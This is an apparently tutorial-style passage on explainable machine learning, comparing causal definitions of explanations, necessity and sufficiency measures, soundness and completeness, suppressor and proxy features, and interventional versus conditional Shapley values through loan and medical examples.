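In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply this theory to machine-learning models. Following earlier work by Mothilal and colleagues, they treat a classifier as a causal model with two layers, in which the pixels do not affect one another and together determine the label.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish an explanation from a cause. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the label in every image under consideration, whatever the other pixels are. At least one of those values must also belong to an actual cause. They illustrate the difference with an election in which a single vote is enough to win. If A and C vote for the candidate, the cause of the victory is the two votes together, because both would have to change to alter the result. But A's vote explains the victory by itself,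 and so does C's. Mothilal and colleagues had used a slightly different definition, under which only the votes of all three possible voters together would explain the result. Chockler and Halpern consider this unreasonable, partly because one photograph of a cat can support several good explanations, such as the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws.

What counts as a cause for one of the two lenders counts as an explanation for the other. Under the OR rule, the pair of problems is the cause, and each problem is an explanation by itself. Under the AND rule, each problem is a cause, and only the pair is an explanation. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a general result of this kind, which Ignatiev and colleagues proved. From all the minimal sets of features that guarantee an output, one can work out all the minimal sets whose change can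 alter it, and vice versa.

Beckers instead defines causes in terms of sufficiency. When the inputs do not affect one another, a feature value is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of actual values that guarantees the output. Beckers stresses that this independence rarely holds in the world, where, for example, a higher income leads to higher savings. It does hold inside a model, because changing one input leaves the others unchanged. The definition counts each problem as a cause under both rules. It also correctly excludes the arrears of the applicant who wanted a small loan, since the bankruptcy guarantees that refusal without them.

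| Definition | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | Neither problem | Each problem |
| Halpern and Pearl, original | Each problem | Each problem |
| Halpern, modified | Only the pair | Each problem |
| Beckers | Each problem | Each problem |
| Explanation, Chockler and Halpern | Each problem | Only the pair |

The five definitions differ in what they mean by "cause" or "explanation", but their results all follow from the same facts about the lenders: the decisions each would make on a record that is clean, has only arrears, has only a bankruptcy, or has both. Beckers's definition is probably closest to what people mean when they ask for the reasons behind a refusal. But it gives the same result for both rules, so the applicant still has to ask separately whether fixing one problem would help.

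Larger models have too many possible inputs to check them all, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which only have to meet the conditions with high probability. They note that tools for images approximate explanations by ranking the pixels and adding them one at a time. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents such a tool, ReX, which runs the classifier without using its internals. In the paper's experiments, ReX was the most efficient tool of this type and found the smallest explanations.

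### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Few features in a real model guarantee an outcome or are indispensable to it, so several researchers measure both properties as degrees. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, introduce a method called LENS. It uses two probabilities, taken over a chosen set of comparison cases. For a factor c, such as having arrears, and an outcome y, such as a refusal:

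Sufficiency = P(y | c)

Necessity = P(c | y)

Sufficiency is the proportion of cases with the factor that have the outcome, and necessity is the proportion of cases with the outcome that have the factor. Pearl's older measures instead describe the effect of changing the factor. His sufficiency is how often adding the factor would bring about the outcome in cases that have neither. His necessity is how often removing the factor would prevent the outcome in cases that have both.

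Suppose that the four possible records are equally common. The measures for arrears are then as follows.

| Measure for arrears | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (LENS) | 1 | ½ |
| Necessity (LENS) | ⅔ | 1 |
| Sufficiency (Pearl) | 1 | ½ |
| Necessity (Pearl) | ½ | 1 |

Both pairs of measures separate the rules that the Shapley values could not. They differ on how necessary arrears are under the OR rule, and the gap can be much larger. In slides about the method, Watson and colleagues give an example with 100 loan applicants, in which the lender approves 5 of the 50 with college degrees and 10 of the 50 without. Only a third of the approved applicants have degrees, so the LENS necessity of a degree for approval is ⅓. If necessity is instead the share of applicants without degrees who are rejected, it is ⅘. Watson and colleagues prefer the lower figure, and the example supports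 them, since applicants without degrees are twice as likely to be approved. But both figures are observed frequencies, and neither shows what the lender would have done if a particular applicant had had a degree.

Learning that requires comparison cases that come from interventions. In most of their experiments, Watson and colleagues construct these cases by copying some feature values from the input being explained into other records, or from other records into the input. LENS then searches the possible feature sets and keeps the minimal ones whose sufficiency reaches a threshold the user chooses. It also reports the proportion of cases with the outcome that are covered by at least one of these sets. For the OR lender it would return arrears and bankruptcy as separate sets, and for the AND lender, the two together as one set.

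The AND pattern appeared in one experiment on a neural network that classified movie reviews. The network misclassified "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the mistake, and replacing any one of them with "plate" corrected it.

Watson and colleagues also relate these measures to Shapley values. The score of a set of features in the Shapley formula is that set's sufficiency, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it increases the sufficiency of the sets it joins. On a German credit dataset, they compared the top features according to SHAP with the best LENS set of the same size, for sizes from one to nine, and the LENS sets were more sufficient on average at every size. This result is expected because LENS selects sets for their sufficiency, but it shows that the features with the highest attributions are not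 always the ones that together best secure the prediction. The main drawback of LENS is that it has to go through all the subsets of features, so it can't be used on images unless the pixels are first grouped into a few meaningful parts.

An input can also have high sufficiency just because the predicted label is common. Chockler and Halpern consider a classifier that detects brain tumors, which are rare. Almost every scan gets the label "no tumor", so almost any single pixel value makes that label very likely, but nobody would accept one pixel as the explanation. They suggest calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor. A lender that approves nearly everyone would have the same problem explaining an approval.

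Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, use the same two words for something else. Their method, FANS, scores a feature by how far perturbing it is necessary and sufficient for a change in the prediction. It looks at inputs near the one it is explaining and asks two questions:

- Where perturbing the feature changed the prediction, how often would the prediction have stayed the same if the other features had changed instead?
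- Where perturbing the other features left the prediction alone, how often would perturbing this feature have changed it?

The first proportion is the probability of necessity and the second is the probability of sufficiency. FANS weights each by how common its starting situation is, adds them, and uses the sum as the feature's importance.

FANS looks at nearby inputs because a feature can matter to a model without mattering at one particular point. Chen and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1, and 0 otherwise. It ignores x₃. If all three inputs are 1 and the reference is 0 for each, no combination of replacements changes the output, so the usual methods give both x₁ and x₃ a score of zero. FANS can give x₁ a positive score because changing it affects the output for some similar inputs. Whether that score is an improvement depends on the question being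 asked, since x₁ made no difference to this particular prediction relative to that reference. In tests on three image datasets and three graph datasets, FANS beat earlier methods on most measures.

A condition that is necessary for a prediction is easy to confuse with a change that is necessary to reverse it. Under the AND rule, arrears are necessary for a refusal, so clearing them is sufficient to reverse it. Clearing them is not necessary, because clearing the bankruptcy would also work. Under the OR rule, arrears are sufficient for a refusal, so clearing them is necessary for approval, but not sufficient for this applicant.

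### Causes relative to a contrast

All of these tests compare what happened with some alternative, which philosophers call the foil, and the answer can change with the foil. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why economic growth in the United States is 2 percent. A good answer for a person who expected 5 percent may be useless to a person comparing the United States with countries whose economies are shrinking. Watson and colleagues observe that a loan applicant probably wants to know why her credit score is below a threshold such as 700, not why it has its exact value.

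For the applicant who scored 4 under f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, the lender's cutoff determines which features caused the refusal.

| Lender refuses scores above | Without the missed payment (score 1) | Without the heavy credit use (score 2) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Approve | Approve | AND rule |
| 1.5 | Approve | Refuse | Missed payment decides |
| 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | OR rule |

The Shapley values are the same in every row because they explain why the score is 4 rather than 0, not why the lender refused. Fernández-Loría and colleagues draw this distinction between explaining a model's prediction and explaining a decision that uses it. They show that a feature with a large weight in the prediction may have no effect on the decision. Here, the heavy credit use has no effect on the decision at a cutoff of 1.5. A lender could instead compute the attribution for the decision, coded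 as 1 or 0, but at cutoffs of 3 and 0.5 each input would get ½, which is uninformative.

A causal claim needs a contrast for the cause as well as for the effect, so Beckers writes that one value "rather than" another caused the output. Suppose an applicant for the loan described earlier earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000. The income guarantees approval whatever the savings are. By Beckers's definition, earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is a cause of the approval, because an income of 200,000 would not guarantee it. Earning 250,000 rather than 230,000 is not a cause, because an income of 230,000 would also guarantee it. The claim "your income caused the approval" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the income used for comparison.

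People tend to choose the contrast by what is normal. A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, but people mention the lightning because oxygen is always there. Lee and colleagues build this preference into their version of the Shapley value by drawing the comparison values from the variables' natural distribution, so that unusual causes count for more. This suits a general account of why something happened, but it is less suited to an applicant with arrears if many people have them, since the arrears may still be what the applicant needs to fix.

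Attribution methods can require a choice of comparison person, as US lenders do when they select reasons for a refusal notice, and this choice can make the attributions differ between the OR and AND rules. Suppose the applicant who has both problems is compared with someone who has only arrears. Under the OR rule, the lender refuses both people, so there is no difference in outcome to attribute and both features get 0. Under the AND rule, the lender approves the other person, and the bankruptcy gets the full 1. Clearing the bankruptcy would make the applicant's record match the comparison record, so these attributions do show whether fixing that one problem would change the decision.

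## Whether an explanation should name all the causes and nothing else

Once experiments have shown which features caused a prediction, it seems natural to expect an explanation to list exactly those features. Fiddler Labs states this as an ideal, in which attributions identify and measure "all and only those factors that are causally responsible for the prediction". The company adds that this is especially important if explanations are to comply with the law and if people are to act on them. This is a vendor's account of what explanations should achieve, not evidence that they should, and the company does not argue for it in detail. The following argument would support it:

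1. An explanation of a prediction is a statement of why the model produced that output.
2. If the output does not depend on a feature, the feature is no part of why.
3. Leaving out a cause misleads people about why.
4. People use explanations to contest decisions, correct records and debug models, and they will do this badly if the list has extra causes or missing ones.

Premise 2 supports naming only the causes, and premise 3 supports naming all of them. A list can meet one requirement without the other. For example, a list of every model input includes every feature that mattered, and an empty list includes nothing irrelevant.

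### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrow two terms from logic for these requirements. An explanation is sound to the extent that it contains "nothing but the truth" about the system, and complete to the extent that it contains "the whole truth". Suppose a lender's model uses only missed payments and credit use, and both raised an applicant's score. An explanation that named only missed payments would be sound but incomplete, while one that named both factors and the applicant's age would be complete but unsound.

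Attributions cannot be complete in the fullest sense. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, concludes that they explain only part of a model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also doubts that they can be perfectly sound. It defines soundness as naming the true causes of a prediction, which it says are in the model's weights and calculations, with some in the training data. But leaving out the weights does not make a statement false. "All the causes" has to mean all the inputs that caused the prediction, because the full causal history would also include the programmers' choices and the electricity supply.

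Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, define both terms formally for image classifiers. Their test keeps the pixels that a heat map ranks highest, turns the rest gray, and runs the network on the result. It averages the probability of a label over different numbers of retained pixels. Let g be this average, and let f be the probability that the network gives the label on the full image. For numbers α and β no greater than 1, the map is

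α-complete if g ≥ αf

β-sound if g ≤ f/β

Values near 1 mean that the map supports the label about as strongly as the network does. For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One method produced a map for "desk" with g = 0.70, which is fully complete. Its map for "desktop computer" had g = 0.29, more than twice the network's probability, so its soundness was below one half. With a stronger penalty for patchy maps, the same method gave 0.65 for "desk" and 0.15 for "desktop computer", so it was slightly less complete but much sounder.

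Earlier tests checked only whether the retained pixels preserved the label, and Gupta and colleagues show why this is not enough. A network gave a picture of a bird at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a frog, but they found a set of pixels in the picture for which g was about 0.71 for "frog". The positions of the gray pixels can also influence the network. A set of pixels can therefore be enough to produce a label without being a reason for the network's output on the full image.

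Neither definition quite matches the requirement to name all and only the causes. A map can be sound in this sense and still include pixels that the network ignores, because keeping them doesn't change any probabilities. Completeness here requires only that the listed pixels be enough for the label, so a complete map can leave out some causes. For example, the lender who refuses anyone with arrears or a bankruptcy would refuse an applicant who has both. A list containing only the arrears would count as complete, since arrears are enough for a refusal, but it would omit the bankruptcy.

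### Features that say nothing about the outcome

Some features affect a model's output even though they carry no information about what the model is predicting. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel of a brain recording, x₁, contains a signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat. Another, x₂, contains only the disturbance. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because subtracting the disturbance leaves the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

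Suppose the signal is 2 and the disturbance is 3, so that x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3 and the output is 2. With a reference of zero for both channels, x₁ gets an attribution of 5 and x₂ gets −3. Setting x₂ to zero while keeping x₁ at 5 would raise the output from 2 to 5, so an attribution that gave x₂ no credit would misdescribe the model. Yet x₂ alone gives no information about the signal.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of the 2013 paper's examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the model is meant to detect, and the second has one of 0.04. The best linear model combines them to reach a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used the weights to find the brain region responsible for some function might cut in the wrong place. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights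 with numbers based on how each channel varies with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal, which does not vary with the heartbeat, so x₂ gets zero. They consider extracting a signal and finding its origin equally important, but say the two aims need different methods.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend this into a general criticism of attribution methods. They propose that a method may assign importance to a feature only if that feature, by itself, is statistically associated with the real outcome, and they call this the statistical association property. They report that LIME, integrated gradients and many other methods lack this property. Shapley values also lack it, although this may depend on how the method fills in absent features.

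Suppressors are probably common. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may adjust for age, and an attribution will then assign importance to it. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the model, and a scientist might wrongly report that age is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method without the property is not reliable for checking models, making discoveries or choosing what to change in the world.

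These are good reasons not to read an attribution as a list of facts about the disease, but they do not show that the attribution is wrong about the model. Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model that cancels out a suppressor "uses" it at all, since intervening on the suppressor need not change the output. In the brain recording, this intervention would mean changing the person's heartbeat, which tests the person, the sensors and the model together. Both channels would change, and the subtraction would cancel the effect. Changing only the number in x₂ tests the model alone, and the output would change.

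The distinction matters to anyone whose record contains a mistake. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A patient who ate nothing and has a glucose reading of 125 has a more than 99 percent chance of having diabetes. A patient with the same reading who ate 100 units of carbohydrates has a less than 0.01 percent chance, because breakfast accounts for the extra glucose. Conventional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative contribution to the prediction of diabetes.

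This would be absurd as a claim about health, since a large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose an alternative that uses a causal diagram of how the data arose and gives breakfast no importance. But suppose a clerk enters 100 units of carbohydrates for a patient who ate nothing, and the model misses the diabetes as a result. To find the mistake, the patient needs an explanation that mentions breakfast.

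Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the remedy for linear models to nonlinear ones, starting from a local linear substitute such as LIME's. They call the credit that suppressors receive "false-positive". The term is right if the attribution is supposed to identify features that carry information about the outcome, but the credit is correct if the attribution is supposed to identify what changed the output.

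Even for scientific discovery, the statistical association property excludes too much. Suppose people have a disease exactly when they carry one of two gene variants but not both. Half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people with the first variant then have the disease, as do half of those without it, and the same is true of the second. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, so a method with the property would have to give both of them zero, even though together they determine who has the disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention finding interactions among genetic factors as a hoped-for use of explanations. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that examining one feature at a time misses interactions, and their method considers features in combination.

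### Proxies

An attribution can name every input that caused a prediction and still leave out what people most want to know. Suppose a lender's model does not use ethnicity as an input, refuses everyone from one zip code, and accepts everyone else. If 80 percent of applicants from one ethnic group live in that zip code, compared with 10 percent of other applicants, the model refuses the group eight times as often. With an applicant from another zip code as the baseline, an accurate attribution for each refusal would give all the credit to the zip code and would not show this disparity.

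Here the zip code is a proxy for ethnicity. Under the definition in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), proxy discrimination occurs when something correlated with a protected class causally influences a system's output. A faithful attribution can establish the causal influence but not the correlation, which is a fact about the population rather than about one person's prediction. An explanation that relied on observed correlations might not even reveal the zip code's influence, because, as Fiddler Labs warns, it could credit income instead.

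*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes a definition of fairness under which this lender would count as fair simply because ethnicity is not an input. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing protected features does not work because other features contain the same information. A name on a resume can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) therefore looks for proxies among the parts of a model, not just its individual inputs. When several harmless-looking features together act as a proxy, a list of their separate contributions may not reveal it.

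Ethnicity is not an input to the zip code lender's model, so adding it to the attributions would repeat the mistake in Rudin's re-arrest example. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) instead combines an explanation of the decision with background knowledge from outside the model. It identifies features that act as unjustified proxies by matching people from different groups who have equal aptitude, a property that is relevant to the task and independent of group membership.

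A faithful attribution can also include a protected feature that the model does not use to anyone's disadvantage. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model might give weight to a protected feature to remove an irrelevant effect from other features. Suppose women score five points lower than men on a test for reasons unrelated to the job, and the model adds those points back. The attribution will correctly assign importance to sex. An auditor who looked only at attributions might object to this model and approve of the zip code lender's model.

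### Short lists

A refusal letter that gives four reasons cannot name every cause if the model has hundreds of features. Suppose a model adds up one term per feature, and an applicant scores 4 compared with a reference of 0. The lender refuses anyone with a score above 3.8. The four largest contributions are 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the fifth is 0.3, and many tiny ones make up the remaining 0.3. If the fifth contribution came from a mistake in the record, correcting it would lower the score to 3.7 and reverse the refusal. But the letter would not mention that feature, so the applicant would not know to check it.

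Whether such a letter misleads depends partly on what it claims. It can truthfully call the four features the largest, accounting for 85 percent of the score, but not the only reasons. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, because a list labelled as partial can leave out causes without misleading anyone. Even so, readers may assume more than they were told. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) discuss cases where people infer incorrect information that an explanation does not state, and they propose pairing explanations to compensate.

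Attribution values can add up to the right total even when the list of causes is incomplete, although researchers sometimes call this additive property "completeness" too. In the gene example, a perfect model returns 0 for a person with both variants or neither. Adding one variant to the person with neither raises the output to 1, and adding the other lowers it back to 0. Averaged over both orders, each variant has a Shapley value of 0. These values add up correctly, but removing either variant alone would change the prediction.

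Some evidence suggests that fuller explanations help people understand a system. Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. The soundest explanations described the actual model, which combined 100 decision trees, and the least sound described a substitute that used one feature. More complete explanations included more kinds of information and more of the similar listeners the system had based its choices on. Participants who received the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding. Most of those who received a middle level of detail scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that level to work best. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though very unsound explanations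 were more demanding to use and reduced participants' trust. The result is only suggestive because so few people were divided among four groups.

The way details are presented also matters. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that showing all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing summaries. When participants could open the details in steps, they took in significantly more and reported a mental load similar to that of people who saw summaries. A lender could give the main reasons in a letter and offer the full list to anyone who wants to check it.

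Readers may be worse at noticing irrelevant additions. *Concreteness and Abstraction*, a set of slides about experiments on explanations, reports that participants did not penalize causally irrelevant information. They preferred as much detail as possible to an account limited to the critical factors. One explanation of a landslide gave the diameter of the sand grains and the exact angle of the slope. If applicants judge refusal letters the same way, they will not object to irrelevant reasons, so the lender has to leave them out.

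### Features that mean nothing by themselves

A list of causes is most useful when each feature means something to the reader, as income does. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and hardly any mean anything alone, so a list of pixels would explain little about why the network labeled the image a cat. Changing a single pixel often leaves the label the same, so a but-for test might find no causes at all. If a cause is instead any pixel that belongs to some minimal set guaranteeing the label, a very large share of the image could qualify.

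Grouping pixels into regions makes the list readable, but the choice of groups can change each feature's score. Suppose a network recognizes a cat only if the ears, the nose and the tail are all visible. If the baseline is an image that shows none of them, each of the three gets a Shapley value of ⅓. If the ears and nose count as a single feature, the head, the head and the tail get ½ each, even though the network and the image are the same.

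In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang study cases where a group's attribution conflicts with the sum of its members' attributions. They relate these conflicts to AND and OR interactions in the model and observe that existing methods take the grouping as given. A lender, for example, must choose whether to treat an applicant's use of three credit cards as three features or one. Fiddler Labs wants attributions to quantify each cause appropriately, but the model alone does not determine the appropriate number.

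### What different uses require

The causes an explanation should list depend on whether the reader wants to contest a decision, correct a record or debug a model. An applicant checking a credit record needs to know about every entry that, if wrong, could have changed the decision, including suppressors. Entries with tiny contributions matter less, unless several are wrong at once. An irrelevant entry wastes some time, but it does more harm if it displaces a real cause from a short letter.

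A developer who wants to delete unused features has a stronger need for both "all" and "only". If the explanation omits a feature that the model uses, the developer could delete it by mistake, and any irrelevant feature it lists would stay in the model. Haufe and colleagues recognize this as a legitimate use and say that no single explanation can serve developers, regulators and doctors at once. The developer's list also has to be global, covering the model's predictions as a whole.

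Debugging can require more than a list of causes. A network might use a watermark as a shortcut, because images of one class happened to carry it in the training data, or as a suppressor, to remove unwanted variation. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions alone cannot distinguish these cases, since the watermark can receive credit in both. In its experiments, models trained on balanced data did equally well on test images where the watermark was balanced, where it was confounded with the class, and where it was absent. A developer who took a highlighted watermark as a sign of a shortcut might therefore try to repair a model that worked.

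A list of what caused the prediction is the wrong basis for choosing a medical treatment. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom can change the prediction without affecting the underlying condition.

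## Correlated inputs: changing a feature or observing it

The earlier Shapley examples replaced absent features with one reference applicant's values, but SHAP and similar tools usually average over many people. When features are correlated, which people are included can determine whether a feature the model doesn't use gets any credit.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

Let S be the set of features that are present, with the applicant's own values x_S. Let X_R be the values of the remaining features, which vary across the population. There are two common definitions of v(S), the score when only the features in S are present:

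Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

E is an average over the population, and the vertical bar restricts it to people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. Suppose the applicant's postcode is present and income is absent. The interventional version combines the applicant's postcode with each person's income and averages the resulting scores. The conditional version does the same but uses only the incomes of people in the applicant's postcode. Either version of v(S) can then be used in the Shapley formula. With no features present, both versions give the average prediction, so the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and that average.

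Interventional values are the single-reference values from earlier, averaged over many reference people. Some papers call them marginal or off-manifold values, and call conditional values observational or on-manifold. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions give the same values only when the features are independent.

### A model that ignores income

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, a refusal, for anyone who lives in a flagged postcode, and 0 for everyone else. The application also records whether the person has a low income, but the model doesn't use this. Half of applicants live in flagged postcodes. Ninety percent of them have low incomes, compared with 10 percent of other applicants, so 90 percent of low-income applicants live in flagged postcodes.

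An applicant with a low income and a flagged postcode gets an output of 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide among the features.

| Features present | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional | v(S), conditional with perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for income differs. If we know just that the applicant has a low income, the conditional version puts the chance of a flagged postcode at 90 percent, while the interventional version leaves it at 50 percent. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values:

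Interventional: postcode = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, income = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: postcode = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, income = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

If every applicant in a flagged postcode has a low income and nobody else does, the two features are perfectly correlated and the conditional values are 0.25 each. Janzing and colleagues use this case to argue against the conditional version.

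Income is a dummy feature here, meaning that changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. The conditional version still gives it credit, because income is evidence about the postcode and therefore changes v. This is consistent with the Shapley property that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, since that property concerns v rather than f. Janzing and colleagues point out that people who explain a model care about whether f depends on the feature.

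### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Income and postcode may affect each other in the world, or something else may affect both. But the entered values do not affect each other, so we can find out what one of them does by changing it.

Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(X = x), means setting X to x instead of observing that it has that value. Observing that an applicant has a low income makes a flagged postcode more likely, but setting the income entry to "low" does not. When the variables are the entries in the model's input, the average output given do(X_S = x_S) equals the interventional formula. This holds whatever the causal relationship between the real characteristics, so the lender does not need to know why income and postcode are correlated.

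Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they assumed that features were independent and used the interventional formula as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional formula gives the right quantity, and that researchers trying to estimate the conditional one more accurately were making SHAP worse.

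Researchers still describe the usual practice differently. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for tree models, compute interventional values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard. So if a lender reports only that it used SHAP, readers can't tell whether a feature in its explanation had any effect on the model.

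Dummy features often receive credit in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version also credited the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

They also found a problem with rare values. Suppose no two applicants have exactly the same value for any feature, such as income or balance. Once any one feature is known, the only matching record is the applicant's own, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share, regardless of what the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One remedy is to average over people with similar values instead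 of identical ones, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data with three and ten features and measurements from smartphones. The interventional values were closer to the correct attributions, which they defined as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, this is the interventional value itself. The experiments therefore show that software can estimate this quantity accurately, but they don't show that it is the right quantity to estimate.

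### Records that nobody has

Combining one person's values with another's can produce records that could not exist, such as a 20-year-old applicant with a 30-year-old bank account. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. If the first two values come from one person and the third from someone else, the product will almost certainly be wrong. The training data contained no such records, so the model was never trained to give sensible outputs for them. Yet those outputs affect the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

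The effect can be large. Return to the case of perfect correlation, where nobody with a low income lives outside a flagged postcode. Suppose the lender's model treats every real applicant as before but returns 2 for the record that nobody has, with a low income and an unflagged postcode. With only income present, the interventional score is now ½(1) + ½(2) = 1.5. The attributions become:

Postcode = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1.5) = 0

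Income = ½(1.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

All of the credit has moved from the postcode to income, although no applicant's output has changed. A dishonest lender could do this on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe models that Slack and colleagues built, which discriminated on real records but behaved differently on the artificial ones that a popular version of SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

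Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid interventional values. They tested interventional and conditional explanations on models that detect outliers. Each of their 10,000 artificial records had 20 features. In normal records, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1 percent of the records, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The models identified every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

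The interventional calculation went wrong by mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1, which turned normal records into outliers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what is unusual about a record. However, the experiment tested explanations against how the records were generated, not against whether changing the other 15 features would have changed the model's output, so it does not show that the interventional values misdescribed the model.

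Another of their experiments used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but its interventional value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. Its conditional values remained similar to the original's. If changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output, zero is the correct attribution for that entry. Frye and colleagues nevertheless regard it as misleading because the two networks treat men and women in nearly the same way. The new network can produce the same disparity through proxies, but as with the zip code lender, an attribution to the inputs cannot show this by itself.

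Conditional values are identical for any two models that agree on all real data. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can be a disadvantage for a refused applicant. If postcode and income are perfectly correlated, a lender that refuses people in flagged postcodes makes the same decisions as a lender that refuses people with low incomes. For both lenders, the conditional values are 0.25 for postcode and 0.25 for income. The interventional values are 0.5 for postcode with the first lender and 0.5 for income with the second. If a clerk has entered the wrong postcode, correcting it will help only with the first lender, and the applicant can't tell from the conditional values which lender this is.

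The objection about impossible records is also not enough to justify the conditional version. When the correlation is 90 percent, all four combinations of postcode and income occur, and the two rarer ones each make up 5 percent of applicants. The interventional calculation uses only records that real people have, but the conditional version still attributes 0.2 to income. A lender that uses interventional values should check how many of the combined records are realistic and how much the attributions depend on the unrealistic ones.

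### Problems with estimating what the data would predict

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22", because the conditional version has its own difficulties. With n features, an exact calculation needs the distribution of the absent features given each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of known ones. These distributions are usually unknown, so the lender has to estimate them with further models, whose errors carry over into the explanation. Researchers have used normal distributions, neural networks and, in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, large pretrained models for tables of data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two current software packages estimate conditional importance without confidence intervals that are proven to be reliable.

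The results also depend on which features are on the list. Suppose the application records annual income and monthly income, which carry the same information, and the model ignores both. Using the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for a duplicated feature, we get the following conditional values when the correlation with postcode is 90 percent:

| Features on the list | Postcode | Annual income | Monthly income |
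|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and annual income | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not listed |
| Postcode and both incomes | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

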